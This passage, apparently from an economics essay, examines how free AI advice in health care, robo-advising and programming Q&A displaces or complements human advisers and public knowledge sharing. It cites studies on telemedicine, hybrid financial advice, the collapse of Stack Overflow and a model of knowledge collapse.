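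Newer data also suggest that 88% is too high for telemedicine in general. Mafi, Vangala and colleagues (2026), in *Telemedicine Adoption, US Ambulatory Visits, and Total Medical Spending, 2019-2023*, followed 3 million insured adults. Areas where telemedicine spread most had 2.4% fewer total visits than would be expected from the areas where it spread least (95% confidence interval: 8.1% fewer to 3.6% more). If telemedicine made up, for example, 10% of visits in the first group of areas and none in the second, and 88% of those telemedicine visits were new, the first group's total would have been almost 10% higher, well outside the interval.

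But these visits include all video and phone appointments, many of them presumably with patients' usual doctors, whose hours are limited. An on-demand company can hire more doctors when demand rises, and a chatbot company doesn't need any. Chatbots should therefore create more new use than any human service, and each use should replace less human care, because a chatbot usually can't write a prescription or order a blood test.

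### Free AI with a doctor to follow

Some companies now offer free machine advice and sell consultations with humans as the next step. Doctronic, an American company, offers free, anonymous consultations with what it calls an AI doctor. Patients who want a prescription, a doctor's note or a second opinion can see a licensed doctor online for $39 or through their insurance. The company says it has provided more than 26.8 million AI consultations. It doesn't publish on its site the share that led to a visit with a doctor, but if 1% had led to a $39 visit, that would be 268,000 visits and about $10 million in fees.

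Part of the demand for the $39 visit comes from the law, because many patients mainly need a doctor's signature. If regulators let machines prescribe more drugs, fewer users would need the visit, even if the machine's advice stayed the same.

Ant Group, the Chinese company behind the payment service Alipay, has built a similar service on a larger scale. Its free assistant, Afu, has more than 30 million monthly users and is connected to about 300,000 doctors and more than 5,000 hospitals, according to City News Service's *Suffering Insomnia?*. Users can book appointments, consult doctors and buy medicines through the app. *Ant upgrades AQ for Doctor in China health platform* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Ant also combined its platform for doctors with its health app in August 2026. Ant can therefore gain from referrals in several ways, but neither company has published how many users would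 otherwise have paid a doctor and how many paid one because of the machine, which are the figures needed for the break-even calculation.

It is also unclear who will pay for the free tier in the long run. Ant spent hundreds of millions of yuan advertising Afu in one month, according to Caixin Global's *China’s Tech Giants Burn Cash to Try to Dominate AI Health Care* (2026), and a senior executive admitted to intense internal debate about the business model. City News Service describes several possible sources of funding. China's health insurance authority added AI-assisted diagnosis to its list of billable services in late 2025, though that covers hospital procedures. Insurers might pay, or the company might take a share of what users spend on appointments and medicines.

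Who funds an assistant is likely to affect its advice. A company that earns money from medicines has a reason to recommend them, and one that earns money from appointments has a reason to send people to doctors. An insurer that pays for those appointments would rather people had fewer of them. The same assistant could therefore increase human consultations under one funder and reduce them under another.

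Investors now pay for much of this advice, but may not always do so. Ant's chief executive says that basic health questions will stay free. The Swedish results suggest that if other companies start to charge, even a modest fee could drive away a large share of users. People who would otherwise have consulted nobody would probably leave first.

### Machines for the poor and people for the rich

Critics fear that free machine advice will become the only care that poor people get. Barnhart (2026), in *Solidarity or Segregation?*, argues that ChatGPT Health could entrench a system in which some patients have clinicians who use AI while others have only a chatbot. Barnhart adds that a chatbot may delay investment in clinics, staff and insurance cover because it seems to meet a need, even though it doesn't make insurance cheaper or appointments easier to get.

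The usual reply is that without machine advice, people would often get no care at all. In the Gallup survey, poorer users were far more likely to have used AI because they could not pay for a visit. More than half of Afu's registered users live in China's smaller cities, where good doctors are scarcer. City News Service cites a World Health Organization estimate that the world is short of about 5 million health workers.

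The critics and their opponents are largely answering different questions. One is whether a person gets better care with a chatbot than without one, given the clinics that exist today. The other is whether the chatbot changes how many clinics there will be. A chatbot could improve access this year and still leave poor people worse off in ten years if it leads to fewer clinics.

The reply about access is strong as long as the advice is better than a guess. The machine may be better than a doctor at some tasks. Caixin Global reports that in a contest in Beijing in December 2024, OpenAI's o1 model scored 314.5 points against 251.5 for a team of experienced doctors, and models have improved a great deal since. A poor patient with a routine question might then get advice as good as a rich patient's, but the rich patient can also use the free machine and can pay for the scan or operation it recommends.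 Barnhart points out that people without a regular doctor also have nobody to catch the machine's mistakes, such as advice to wait in an emergency.

The effect on funding is much less certain, and Barnhart presents it only as a risk to expect. Voters concerned only with the total amount of care might fund clinics less once a machine provides some of it, much as the children in an earlier example visited their mother less when she had a robot. Whether this does harm depends on how likely the clinic was to exist without the machine.

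Suppose 1,000 people a year in a poor district need advice. A clinic would give good advice to 900 of them, and a chatbot alone would give it to 600. If the clinic had a 20% chance of opening, the district could expect good advice for 180 people without the chatbot and at least 600 with it. If the clinic had a 90% chance of opening and the chatbot reduced that to 50%, the expected number would fall from 810 to 750. The critics' argument is therefore stronger the more likely a government was to invest.

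A clinic can also lose its funding without any political decision. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 clients who each pay £100 a year, and its costs are fixed at £90,000 a year. If 200 clients leave for a free chatbot, its income falls to £80,000 and it has to close unless it finds 100 new clients. If it closes, the other 800 lose their doctor, including those who never used the chatbot.

This can't happen in the same way if the clinic's income doesn't depend on visits. In Västra Götaland, ordinary clinics get almost all their public money as a fixed sum per registered patient. A clinic whose patients take simple problems to an app keeps its money and has more time for everyone else. But the region also pays the app company for each consultation, and Ellegård and colleagues estimate that the price was almost twice what an extra consultation cost to provide. They point out that the resulting profit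 comes from taxpayers or, if the health budget is fixed, from patients whose problems can't be treated online. A chatbot would also draw on the health budget if it billed the state for each conversation, but not if investors paid for it.

Barnhart proposes that chatbots hand patients over to human services, but concedes that this does not remove the reasons people went without care, such as cost. A government could pay for the referred visit. If the machine in the first example sends 10% of its 5,000 new users to a doctor and half of them can't pay £40, the subsidy would cost £10,000 and the human service would gain 250 clients. But a company that owns both the machine and the human service could then earn £40 from the state for each poor patient it alarmed, so the government would need someone outside the company to check the referrals.

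## Financial advice: automated, human and hybrid

A robo-adviser is a service that uses an algorithm to choose and manage a client's investments. The client answers questions about age, income, goals and attitude to risk, and the software picks a mix of shares, bonds and cash. It usually buys index funds, which track a whole market cheaply. When rising share prices push the mix off target, the software rebalances it by selling some shares and buying bonds.

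Software that manages a client's portfolio takes over the technical part of a financial adviser's job. It leaves human advisers much of the planning around tax, debt and inheritance, and the work of reassuring clients. A client whose savings have just fallen by a fifth may want to sell everything, and part of the adviser's job is to talk them out of it. Some firms leave out this planning and reassurance and charge less. Others sell a hybrid service, in which software runs the portfolio and a human adviser talks to the client.

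Vanguard's hybrid service managed $115 billion in early 2019, more than all other American robo-advisers combined, according to *The diversification and welfare effects of robo-advising* (Rossi and Utkus, 2024). It charged clients at most 0.30% of their assets a year.

### Clients who stay

*Human Financial Advice in the Age of Automation* (Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues, 2025) uses data from a large American hybrid service to test whether the human adviser matters when an algorithm chooses the portfolio. New clients got whichever adviser was free for a first call. For each client, the researchers rated the adviser by the share of the adviser's other clients who stayed. They excluded the client's own decision because a client who quit would otherwise lower the adviser's rating and make the adviser look responsible. They then compared advisers above and below the median.

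| | High-retention advisers | Low-retention advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Clients still enrolled after one year | 96.2% | 95.5% |
| Clients still enrolled after three years | 90.6% | 86.8% |
| Clients who quit in the month after a gain | 0.35% | 0.45% |
| Clients who quit in the month after a loss | 0.35% | 0.58% |
| Time in meetings per client per year | 133 minutes | 115 minutes |
| Client's time on the firm's website per year | 401 minutes | 467 minutes |

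The adviser made no measurable difference to the portfolio or its returns, so these gaps must come from something else advisers do. High-retention advisers arranged more meetings in good times, and their clients hardly reacted to losses. Low-retention advisers talked to their clients more after markets had fallen, when it was often too late. Their clients were also more likely to say they were leaving because they disagreed with the service's methods or wanted to manage their own money. But the extra 18 minutes a year may not be why clients stayed, because advisers who arrange more meetings may also be warmer or explain things better.

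The evidence that advisers persuade people to join is weaker. In *Who Benefits from Robo-advising?*, Rossi and Utkus (2020) studied 319,147 people who had considered Vanguard's service, 31% of whom joined. People were 7 percentage points more likely to join if an adviser arranged an appointment in the month they began enrolling. But nobody could join without talking to an adviser, so keen clients may simply have reached that step sooner. In the published version, Rossi and Utkus say only that human advisers "may play a role".

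### A model of distrust

In an earlier version of their study, Greig and colleagues divided distrust of algorithms into three parts: a dislike of dealing with an algorithm, pessimism about its returns, and uncertainty about them. A human adviser might reduce any of the three. In the 2025 model, a client's lifetime utility is

log(final wealth) + *u* × (number of months enrolled)

Here *u* is the satisfaction or discomfort of being in the service, apart from the money. The client doesn't know how much better the algorithm invests than she would. She starts with an estimate *m*, which she trusts as much as if it rested on *n* months of past returns. After a month in which the algorithm beats her alternative by *r*, her new estimate is

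*m* + (*r* − *m*) ÷ (*n* + 1)

She quits when the expected benefit of staying, including *u*, falls below zero. An adviser can therefore keep her by raising *u*, or by raising *n* so that one bad month matters less.

Greig and colleagues estimate from the pattern of quitting that *n* is about 235 months with a high-retention adviser and 140 with a low-retention one. If returns in the first year are 10 percentage points worse than expected, a client with a high-retention adviser lowers her estimate of the annual advantage by about 0.5 points, and a client with a low-retention adviser lowers hers by 0.8. About 90% of the benefit comes from a higher *u* rather than from this extra confidence. The higher *u* is worth as much to the client as an extra 0.3% a year in returns, roughly the fee for the service.

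The 2025 model can't test pessimism, because it assumes that all clients start with the correct estimate on average. The evidence that clients learn is mixed. If they do, experienced clients should react less to a bad month than new ones. This was true of clients with high-retention advisers, but with low-retention advisers the two groups reacted about equally. The model puts the value of a better adviser at 9.6% of a client's initial wealth, or nearly $73,000 for the average account of about $758,000. This is hard to believe, and the estimate may be so high because *u* includes whatever keeps people enrolled that returns and confidence can't explain, including habit.

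Better advisers keep more clients, and this finding does not depend on the model. It is a case of complementarity in demand. The software can produce the portfolio without human help, but clients use it for longer when a good adviser comes with it. In a hybrid service, the cheap portfolio also increases demand for advisers, because every client it attracts needs one. Clients average 124 minutes of meetings a year, so 1,000 new clients create about 2,070 hours of human work, more than one full-time job.

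### A banker's final say

Every client in that study had access to a human, so the study compares better advisers with worse ones. An experiment at a German savings bank comes closer to comparing advice with and without a human. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) built an AI that recommended how to invest in personal loans, then let bankers see its recommendations and make the final decision. The bankers changed some of the advice, but its average quality stayed the same.

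The researchers then gave customers money to invest. After making a first choice, customers received advice either from the AI alone or from a banker who had finalised it with AI help, and could change their minds. They followed the bankers' advice more closely, especially for riskier loans. A third group received the bankers' advice without being told that AI was involved, and followed it about as closely as customers who knew. This suggests that customers did not think a banker with an AI gave better advice than a banker alone. A separate online experiment pointed to emotional trust as the reason people followed the bankers' advice.

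The banker therefore makes the machine's advice more acceptable without making it better. Customers in the experiment gained from following the advice, but the same trust would also lead them to follow bad advice. Involving a banker may not preserve much human work. If customers mainly want to know that a banker had the final say, a bank might get the same effect from a banker who spends one minute on each case instead of twenty.

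### Whom the service displaced

Whether a hybrid service increases human work overall depends on what its clients did before. The roughly 55,000 investors Rossi and Utkus studied had managed their own money at Vanguard, so the service mostly displaced their own effort, at least for that money. They each saved about six hours a year, or closer to four if the six-hour figure excludes meetings with the adviser.

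The investors who gained most had owned few shares, few foreign investments or few index funds. On average, the share of wealth in index funds rose from 46% to 81%, and the share in international funds rose from 11% to 31%. The Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk, rose by 16% because risk fell, even though expected returns also fell slightly. The investors chose to join, and Rossi and Utkus call their results descriptive, but the algorithm made the changes to the portfolios, so another cause seems unlikely.

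For the median investor, with about $408,000, the 0.30% fee comes to about $1,220 a year. Cheaper funds save about $530, and Rossi and Utkus value the six hours at $450. To justify the fee, lower risk and peace of mind would have to be worth the remaining $240, which seems likely for someone who used to hold a few risky shares but not for someone who already owned index funds.

The study left out people who came to Vanguard from a traditional adviser, and their number could determine whether hybrid advice increases or reduces total human work. Suppose a traditional adviser spends ten hours a year on each client and a hybrid adviser spends two. Each client who switches from a traditional adviser removes eight hours of human work, and each client who had no adviser before adds two. Total hours then rise only if fewer than one client in five came from a traditional adviser.

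### Advice that carries itself out

Software may also keep people invested without a human. *On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets* (Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer, 2026) tested this with 742 people in Britain over ten weeks. Each had £50 of experimental money to divide every week among up to four assets, and the researchers paid 100 of them the final value of their portfolio. One asset, like cash, carried no risk, but it lost 10% a week. Another was a poor choice because a mix of the others always paid more.

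One group received no advice. A second group saw an algorithm's recommendation, based on their attitude to risk, and could ignore it. For a third group, the algorithm invested the money unless they overruled it.

| | No advice | Advice they could ignore | Advice carried out by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held only the cash-like asset in week 10 | 39% | 25% | 0.4% |
| Rebalanced in the right direction | 19% of weeks | 40% | 90% |
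| Average loss from poor choices | £10.00 | £5.37 | £2.55 |

The last row compares each portfolio with the best one for that person's attitude to risk. It expresses the gap as a guaranteed sum of money, so it doesn't depend on luck. Of the £7.45 that the default saved, £4.63 came from having advice at all and £2.82 from not having to act on it. The algorithm's advice couldn't fall short of the best portfolio, because the researchers had programmed it with the best answer. The experiment therefore measures how far people follow good advice, not the quality of real robo-advice.

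About 80% of people in every group agreed to take part at the start, so offering an algorithm did not make them more willing. A human adviser might have helped at this stage, but the experiment did not include one.

A default may help keep people invested, as the better advisers did in the hybrid service. But participants couldn't withdraw their money, so the experiment did not test whether a default stops people from quitting. People in the default group strayed further from the algorithm's portfolio after a week in which every risky asset had lost money. Clients may want reassurance after a loss even when software does all the work.

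### What clients say they want

*Quantifying the investor's view on the value of human and robo-advice* (Costa and Henshaw, 2022) reports a July 2021 survey of 1,518 American investors by researchers at Vanguard, which sells both human and automated advice. Among people with only a human adviser, 93% said that if they had to leave that adviser, they would look for a service that included a human, including 17% who wanted a mix of human and digital advice. Among people with only a robo-adviser, 88% were willing to work with a human in future.

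Costa and Henshaw conclude that robo-services are no threat to human advisers, but they asked the two groups different questions. The first group had to choose a replacement, while the second only had to say how willing they were to work with a human, and neither question included a price. Someone willing to see a human adviser may not be willing to pay 1% a year for it. The second figure also comes from only 135 people.

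Preferences varied by task. For building a relationship, 76% preferred a human and 16% a digital service. For diversifying investments, 35% preferred a human and 38% a digital service. This matches how hybrid services divide the work. However, clients are poor judges of what they get for their money. Those with human advisers believed the adviser added five percentage points a year to their returns, far more than most advisers could plausibly add.

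The survey predates ChatGPT, but a newer one also found a preference for humans. Advisorpedia's *Getting Financial Advice in the Age of AI* reports that 52% of Americans would prefer to talk to a human for financial advice and 10% would choose an AI tool alone.

### General chatbots and the adviser's fee

People can now ask a general chatbot how to invest. King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) describes a study in which 190 professional advisers and nine AI models chose portfolios for the same ten fictional wealthy clients. Most of the models were more cautious than the humans. After 20 years, £100,000 would grow to an estimated £230,700 under the average human recommendation and £189,100 under the most cautious AI's.

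A typical adviser's fee of 1% a year would reduce the human figure to £190,300, and at fees above 1.03% the client would end up with more money by following even the most cautious AI. With Vanguard's fee of 0.30%, the same method gives about £218,000. A hybrid service at that fee would therefore leave the client with more than either the most cautious AI or an adviser charging 1%, provided its portfolios were as good as the average human recommendation.

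That advantage exists only when the chatbot is too cautious, and some chatbots are not. One version of GPT-5.2 closely matched the overall pattern of human recommendations, and some newer models took more risk than the humans did. Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025) also found a fault in the human advisers, who tended to recommend portfolios like their own, though less so with age and experience. Help with choosing a portfolio is therefore becoming a weak reason to pay a human. But a client who only asks a chatbot for advice still has to act on it, and in the British experiment many people who had good advice did not act on it.

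Chatbots may also be persuasive without a human's help. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was clearly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. The effect was just as large when people knew that the chatbot came from a bank with an interest in their choice. Human advisers paid to persuade had a significantly smaller effect.

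This seems to conflict with the German experiment, in which customers followed advice more closely when a banker had the final say. One possible explanation is that a chatbot, unlike a bare recommendation, can argue for its advice and answer objections. If so, human advisers may matter less as a source of trust as people get used to talking to machines about money. But a bank could also use a persuasive chatbot to sell its own worse funds, which would give customers a new reason to want an independent human adviser.

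Job losses among advisers could be hard to see. Roberts (2026) reports that 110,000 American financial advisers are expected to retire by 2034. If firms hired only 60,000 people to replace them, the profession would lose 50,000 jobs without any layoffs. AI might not be the cause, because firms may have wanted more advisers than they could find.

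## Unpaid answers online and the stock of shared knowledge

Much of the free advice online comes from volunteers. On Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask and answer questions, anyone can read the answers, vote on them and find them years later through a search engine. A chatbot's answer usually helps only the person who asked. So when a programmer asks a chatbot instead of posting a question, other people lose the answer a volunteer might have written.

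Stack Overflow is the best-measured case of machines displacing human advice because its posts are public and dated. The site now receives a very small fraction of the new questions it did before ChatGPT appeared, although it was already in decline.

### How much of the decline came from AI

The first studies cover the six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compares Stack Overflow with four sites where ChatGPT should have mattered less. Two were Russian and Chinese programming sites, chosen because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in those countries, and two were mathematics sites, chosen because the free ChatGPT was then bad at mathematics. Relative to these sites, the number of questions and answers on Stack Overflow fell by 15% on average and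 by 25% after six months. The true effect was probably larger, since some users of the comparison sites must have turned to ChatGPT too.

*Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?* gives similar estimates for questions alone, a fall of 14.09% on average and 27.88% by May 2023.

Further falls followed. The table gives monthly counts from Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow, as reported in KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026).

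| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT released) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The counts change a little with the date of the query. Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall*, for example, gives 3,862 for December 2025. The counts also leave out deleted questions. Moderators have had longer to delete old questions than new ones, so the real decline is probably slightly steeper than the counts show.

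Almost half of the fall in the site's monthly questions to December 2025 came before ChatGPT, but the decline was much faster afterward. Monthly questions fell by 98,000, or 47%, in the almost nine years from their peak in March 2014 to November 2022. They fell by another 105,000, or 96% of those that were left, in the three years to the end of 2025.

If questions had kept falling as they did before ChatGPT, the site would have received roughly 74,000 to 87,000 in December 2025. The lower figure assumes that questions fell by the same number each month, and the higher figure assumes that they fell by the same percentage. The actual count was about 95% lower than either.

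AI may not be responsible for all of that 95%. Many programmers blame the site's culture, saying that moderators quickly closed questions as duplicates and regulars were rude to beginners, and this may have got worse. Losing volunteers also makes a site a worse place to ask, which drives more people away. Researchers can no longer separate these causes by comparing Stack Overflow with mathematics sites, because chatbots are now good at mathematics. Still, there is no sign in the site's earlier history that it would have emptied within three years without AI.

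The crowd-out ratio is still probably tiny. If programmers now ask chatbots 10 million questions a month (an invented figure), the 105,000 questions that Stack Overflow has lost since November 2022 give a ratio of about 1%. Most of what people ask a chatbot would never have become a post, because writing one takes time and strangers may reply unkindly.

The volunteers' motives mattered less on Stack Overflow than motives do in a family. Children may visit their mother less because she has a robot, but Stack Overflow's volunteers answered less mainly because people posted fewer questions. This limited even the volunteers who get a warm glow from answering.

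### What people still ask each other

*Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?* finds that ChatGPT was more likely to displace simpler questions and those of low or middling quality, so the average quality of the remaining questions rose. People also seem to have written better questions, perhaps because they used ChatGPT to sort out the basics before posting.

By contrast, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found little change in the votes that posts received, and similar falls in posting among beginners and experts. They concluded that ChatGPT was displacing good posts as well as bad ones. The two results may be compatible, because a better question read by fewer people could get the same number of votes.

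The number of posts about the most widely used programming languages, such as Python and JavaScript, fell more than average. ChatGPT had more text about those languages to learn from, much of it presumably from Stack Overflow.

Questions declined less in communities with strong social ties. Gordon Burtch and colleagues found that after ChatGPT's release, questions fell on Stack Overflow but not in comparable communities on Reddit, where members chat more. Ma, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities*, say the difference arises because a chatbot can supply information but not much company. This fits the evidence on companionship, which shows that people often got some social contact from asking for advice. But Burtch's study dates from the first months of ChatGPT, and social ties may only have delayed a decline.

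Changes in posting after ChatGPT's release also varied across Reddit. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (Kim, Vitale and colleagues, 2026) summarises other research in which newcomers posted more in communities about factual topics, while experts posted less in some communities with many loyal members. A chatbot can help a newcomer write a post, so it may add to human discussion even on subjects where it gives good answers.

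### Who answers now

Kim and colleagues compared how different kinds of Stack Overflow users behaved in the year before ChatGPT's release and the year after. They called people askers if at least 80% of their posts in the first year were questions, and answerers if at least 80% were answers. Both groups are small because about 95% of users had posted fewer than ten times, which was too little to classify them.

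After ChatGPT's release, askers posted fewer questions but more answers. Their answers also became more similar to an OpenAI model's answers to the same questions, so some askers were probably using AI to write. But the people whose questions they answered accepted a smaller share of these answers than before.

Answerers wrote fewer answers, and a larger share of those answers were accepted. These users asked roughly as many questions as before, but more often about new and fast-growing topics. One would expect this if chatbots had taken over familiar problems and experts were handling the rest.

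The way Kim and colleagues defined the groups probably exaggerates some of these changes. To count as an asker, a person had to write few answers in the first year but could write any number in the second. Some people who started as learners would have begun answering even without ChatGPT. Similarly, people who answer a lot in one year tend to answer less in the next. The study has no comparison site to show how large these ordinary changes are.

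The growing likeness to AI answers is harder to explain away. The answerers' retreat also appears in other reporting. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) reports that high-reputation users have been leaving at an accelerating rate.

AI can both help volunteers and tire them. According to *Examining the Impact of Generative AI on Users' Voluntary Knowledge Contribution*, Stack Overflow users who adopted ChatGPT wrote more answers a day, and the answers were shorter and easier to read. With intensive use, however, the effort of understanding and checking ChatGPT's output reduced the gain. So AI can increase the number of answers each volunteer writes while the site's total falls, because it also reduces the number of questions people ask there.

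### Banning machine-written answers

Between ChatGPT's release and April 2023, 18 of the roughly 180 communities on Stack Exchange banned AI-generated content. Moderators used detection software and their own judgement to find and remove it, and could suspend people who posted it. Users could still ask a chatbot elsewhere.

Ma and colleagues used difference-in-differences to compare 15 of these communities with 85 similar ones that had no ban. They measured how many questions people asked and how many got an answer within eight hours that the asker accepted. The table converts their logarithmic results to exact percentages.

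| Communities | Questions asked | Share solved within eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| All | +14% | −3.3 points |
| Science and technology | No clear change | No clear change |
| Other subjects | +25% | −6.7 points |
| AI less reliable on the topic | +25% | No clear change |
| AI more reliable on the topic | No clear change | −5.1 points |

For the last two rows, two people with graduate-level expertise graded ChatGPT's answers to 1,612 old questions against the answers the askers had accepted. In communities where ChatGPT did badly, a ban removed bad answers, which gave people more reason to ask. The ban also took a useful tool away from volunteers in communities where ChatGPT did well, and questions there took longer to solve. About 15% of questions in those communities normally got a quick solution, so a loss of 5.1 points means about a third fewer quick solutions.

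The overall effects are less certain than those for non-scientific subjects. Several communities banned AI within weeks of ChatGPT's release, which left little time to observe them before the bans. When Ma and colleagues used a method designed for bans that start at different times, the effects were statistically significant for non-scientific subjects but no longer significant for all communities together.

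The bans' effects also seem too large to come only from removing machine-written answers. Detection software flagged only 3.6% of answers as machine-written, or roughly four per 100 questions, since each question got about one answer. Even if each of those four had quickly solved a question, removing them would have lowered the share of quickly solved questions by about four points, not 6.7. Either the software missed a lot of AI use or the bans changed behaviour in other ways. Ma and colleagues found that questions became longer and more subjective after a ban, which would make them slower to answer.

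They also argue that bans attracted questions in communities where people value social contact. The evidence is weak, because the estimated increase was 12% in the more sociable communities and 15% in the less sociable ones. Only the 12% increase was statistically significant, because it was estimated more precisely.

Ma and colleagues describe an earlier study by Wang and Zheng, which found that both questions and answers fell after a ban. Its data came mostly from Stack Overflow, where programmers could get decent answers from AI, so the two studies may not conflict. If a ban's effect depends on how reliable AI is, a ban would probably do less good today than in early 2023, because chatbots are now reliable on many more topics. On those topics, a ban would slow down volunteers without bringing in more questions.

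### A model of knowledge collapse

Much of the knowledge that programmers and chatbots draw on came from sites like Stack Overflow, though programmers may not miss the site if a chatbot solves their problems faster. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models what happens when people stop adding to shared knowledge.

In their model, a good decision takes two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge, such as how a disease works or what a bond is, applies to everyone. Personal knowledge, such as a patient's symptoms or an investor's plans, is specific to the case. The two are complements, and personal knowledge is worth nothing on its own. For example, a list of symptoms doesn't help someone who doesn't know what causes them.

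Effort produces both case-specific and general knowledge. A doctor who works through a puzzling case learns what is wrong with the patient and also a little about the disease, which other doctors can then use. But the doctor's reward comes only from solving the case, so nobody considers the contribution to general knowledge when deciding how hard to work.

In the simplest version, a person with general knowledge *X* and personal knowledge *Y* gets

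*G*(*X*) × *G*(*Y*) − cost of effort

where *G* is the chance of being right, which rises with knowledge but by less and less. Personal knowledge is the sum of what the person knew already (*s*), what they learn through effort (*e*) and what the machine tells them (*A*, its accuracy):

*Y* = *s* + *e* + *A*

Suppose people are right about general matters 80% of the time, and an hour's effort raises their chance of being right about their own case from 60% to 70%. If a good decision requires being right about both, the hour raises the chance of one by 8 percentage points, from 48% to 56%. If people were right about general matters only 40% of the time, the same hour would add 4 points. If general knowledge stayed at 80% but a machine had already raised the chance of being right about their own case to 90%, and an hour's effort could raise it only to 92%, the hour would add 1.6 points. Better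 general knowledge therefore encourages effort, while machine advice about people's own cases discourages it.

The shared stock grows with everyone's effort and goes out of date as the world changes. If *N* people pool what they learn, next year's stock *X*′ follows from this year's:

1/*X*′ = 1/(*X* + *Ne*) + *d*

Here *d* is the rate at which knowledge goes out of date. With *d* at 0.05 and contributions of 1 a year, a stock of 4 stays constant, because 1/5 + 0.05 = 1/4. If machine advice halves the contributions, the stock falls towards 2.9. But a smaller stock makes effort less rewarding, so people contribute even less, and the stock falls further.

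Whether the stock of shared knowledge sinks to nothing depends on the elasticity of effort, which is roughly the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by 1%. When the stock is already very low and then halves, maintaining it takes only a quarter of the previous effort, since there is less knowledge to go out of date. But the reward for effort also falls, to about 71% of what it was. The stock recovers if the elasticity is below 4 and keeps shrinking if it is above 4. With an elasticity of 2, for example, effort falls to half its previous level, which is more than the quarter needed. With an elasticity of 6, it falls to an eighth, which is too little to maintain the stock.

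Above 4, a society that starts with too little general knowledge ends up with none. A more accurate machine raises the minimum a society needs to start with, and beyond a certain accuracy every society loses all its general knowledge, however much it had at first. Below 4, starting with little knowledge doesn't lead to this loss, but general knowledge still declines as the machine improves.

An elasticity of 4 is high, since it means that people whose reward fell by 10% would cut their effort by about a third. But the threshold depends on how closely public contributions follow private effort. Acemoglu and colleagues show that if contributions fall twice as fast as effort in percentage terms, the threshold drops from 4 to 2. The decline of Stack Overflow suggests that contributions can fall much faster, because programmers have almost stopped posting problems there even though they still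 spend their days solving them.

### Why better advice can leave people worse off

A more accurate machine raises welfare directly, because people decide better when they know more about their own case, but lowers it indirectly, by eroding the general knowledge they also rely on. The direct gain shrinks as the machine improves, because advice that is already right 95% of the time can't get much better. The indirect loss grows, because each bit of general knowledge matters more when little is left. The numbers below are invented, but they follow the pattern the model predicts in the long run.

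| Machine | Right about general matters | Right about own case | Right about both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 60% | 54% |
| Fairly accurate | 85% | 80% | 68% |
| Very accurate | 60% | 95% | 57% |
| Nearly perfect | 40% | 99% | 40% |

The table leaves out the effort people save, which counts as a benefit in the model. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that under fairly mild conditions, welfare still falls once accuracy passes a certain point with this benefit included. This is true even when the elasticity is below 4 and there is no trap.

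People in the model act reasonably. Given the stock of knowledge they inherit, they are better off with the machine's advice than without it, but the harm falls on those who come later. This harm would occur even without the loss of individual skill that worries doctors and their employers.

Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that a regulator could deliberately make the machine's advice less accurate. It would first suppress the advice until general knowledge had recovered, then allow it up to the optimal level of accuracy. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point out that no company wants to make its product worse and that a country acting alone would fall behind. For medical advice, the policy would also give today's patients answers that the regulator knew were worse than they could be.

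Better pooling of what people learn is a more attractive remedy, because in the model it always raises welfare. An employer could, for example, publish the solutions its staff reach with a chatbot, which would otherwise stay in private conversations. Who does the pooling may also matter. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, presents a companion model in which AI systems trained on local or specialised data improve learning, while replacing them with a single global system makes people worse informed about at least one thing.

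### Is Stack Overflow an example?

Stack Overflow fits one step of the model, in which people who get machine advice contribute less to shared knowledge, but it doesn't show that general knowledge has shrunk. The site's head of community, quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), says that critics confuse a change in how people get knowledge with its disappearance. Programmers may be working through the same problems in private chats, company wikis and discussion pages attached to software projects. Kallel and El Louadi consider this the central difficulty in testing the model, because researchers can't tell from a single site's numbers whether people are producing the knowledge elsewhere or have stopped producing it.

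Moving questions into private chats still does harm, because the next person with the same problem can't see the answer. They have to ask again and may get a slightly different one. The company that runs the chatbot can learn from both conversations, but its competitors and the public can't. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that this could entrench whichever company got ahead first. A public archive would then have become a private one, which is a different problem from collapse and perhaps a more likely one.

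Kallel and El Louadi suggest watching whether AI advice gets worse in fields where people have stopped contributing. So far this has not happened in programming, where models have improved greatly while contributions to Stack Overflow collapsed. But this evidence tests their version of the theory better than the original by Acemoglu and colleagues. In the original's main equations, the machine's accuracy about personal matters never falls. Its advice becomes useless because people no longer know enough to benefit from it.

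### Objections to the model

Hollis Robbins objects that everyone in the model is the same. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, she compares human knowledge to human child-rearing, in which women past childbearing age help to keep their grandchildren alive. Every profession has older experts who teach, write and correct others because they care about the field or their reputation in it. They still have these reasons when a machine solves individual cases. Her argument is against the assumption that people produce general knowledge only as a by-product of solving their own problems.

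The objection is mathematically sound, and a few such experts can prevent a collapse, although the loss is still serious. In the example above, suppose they supply a twentieth of the original contributions and everyone else stops. The stock then falls from 4 to about 1 instead of to zero. With the formula Acemoglu and colleagues use for *G*, the chance of being right about general matters falls from 95% to 68%.

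Robbins may overestimate how independent the experts are of the people who ask questions. On Stack Overflow, the people who mainly answered questions also contributed less after ChatGPT's release, perhaps because they had fewer questions to answer. An expert who likes teaching needs someone who wants to learn. If beginners take all their questions to a machine, the experts may stop contributing too, unless a university or employer pays them to continue.

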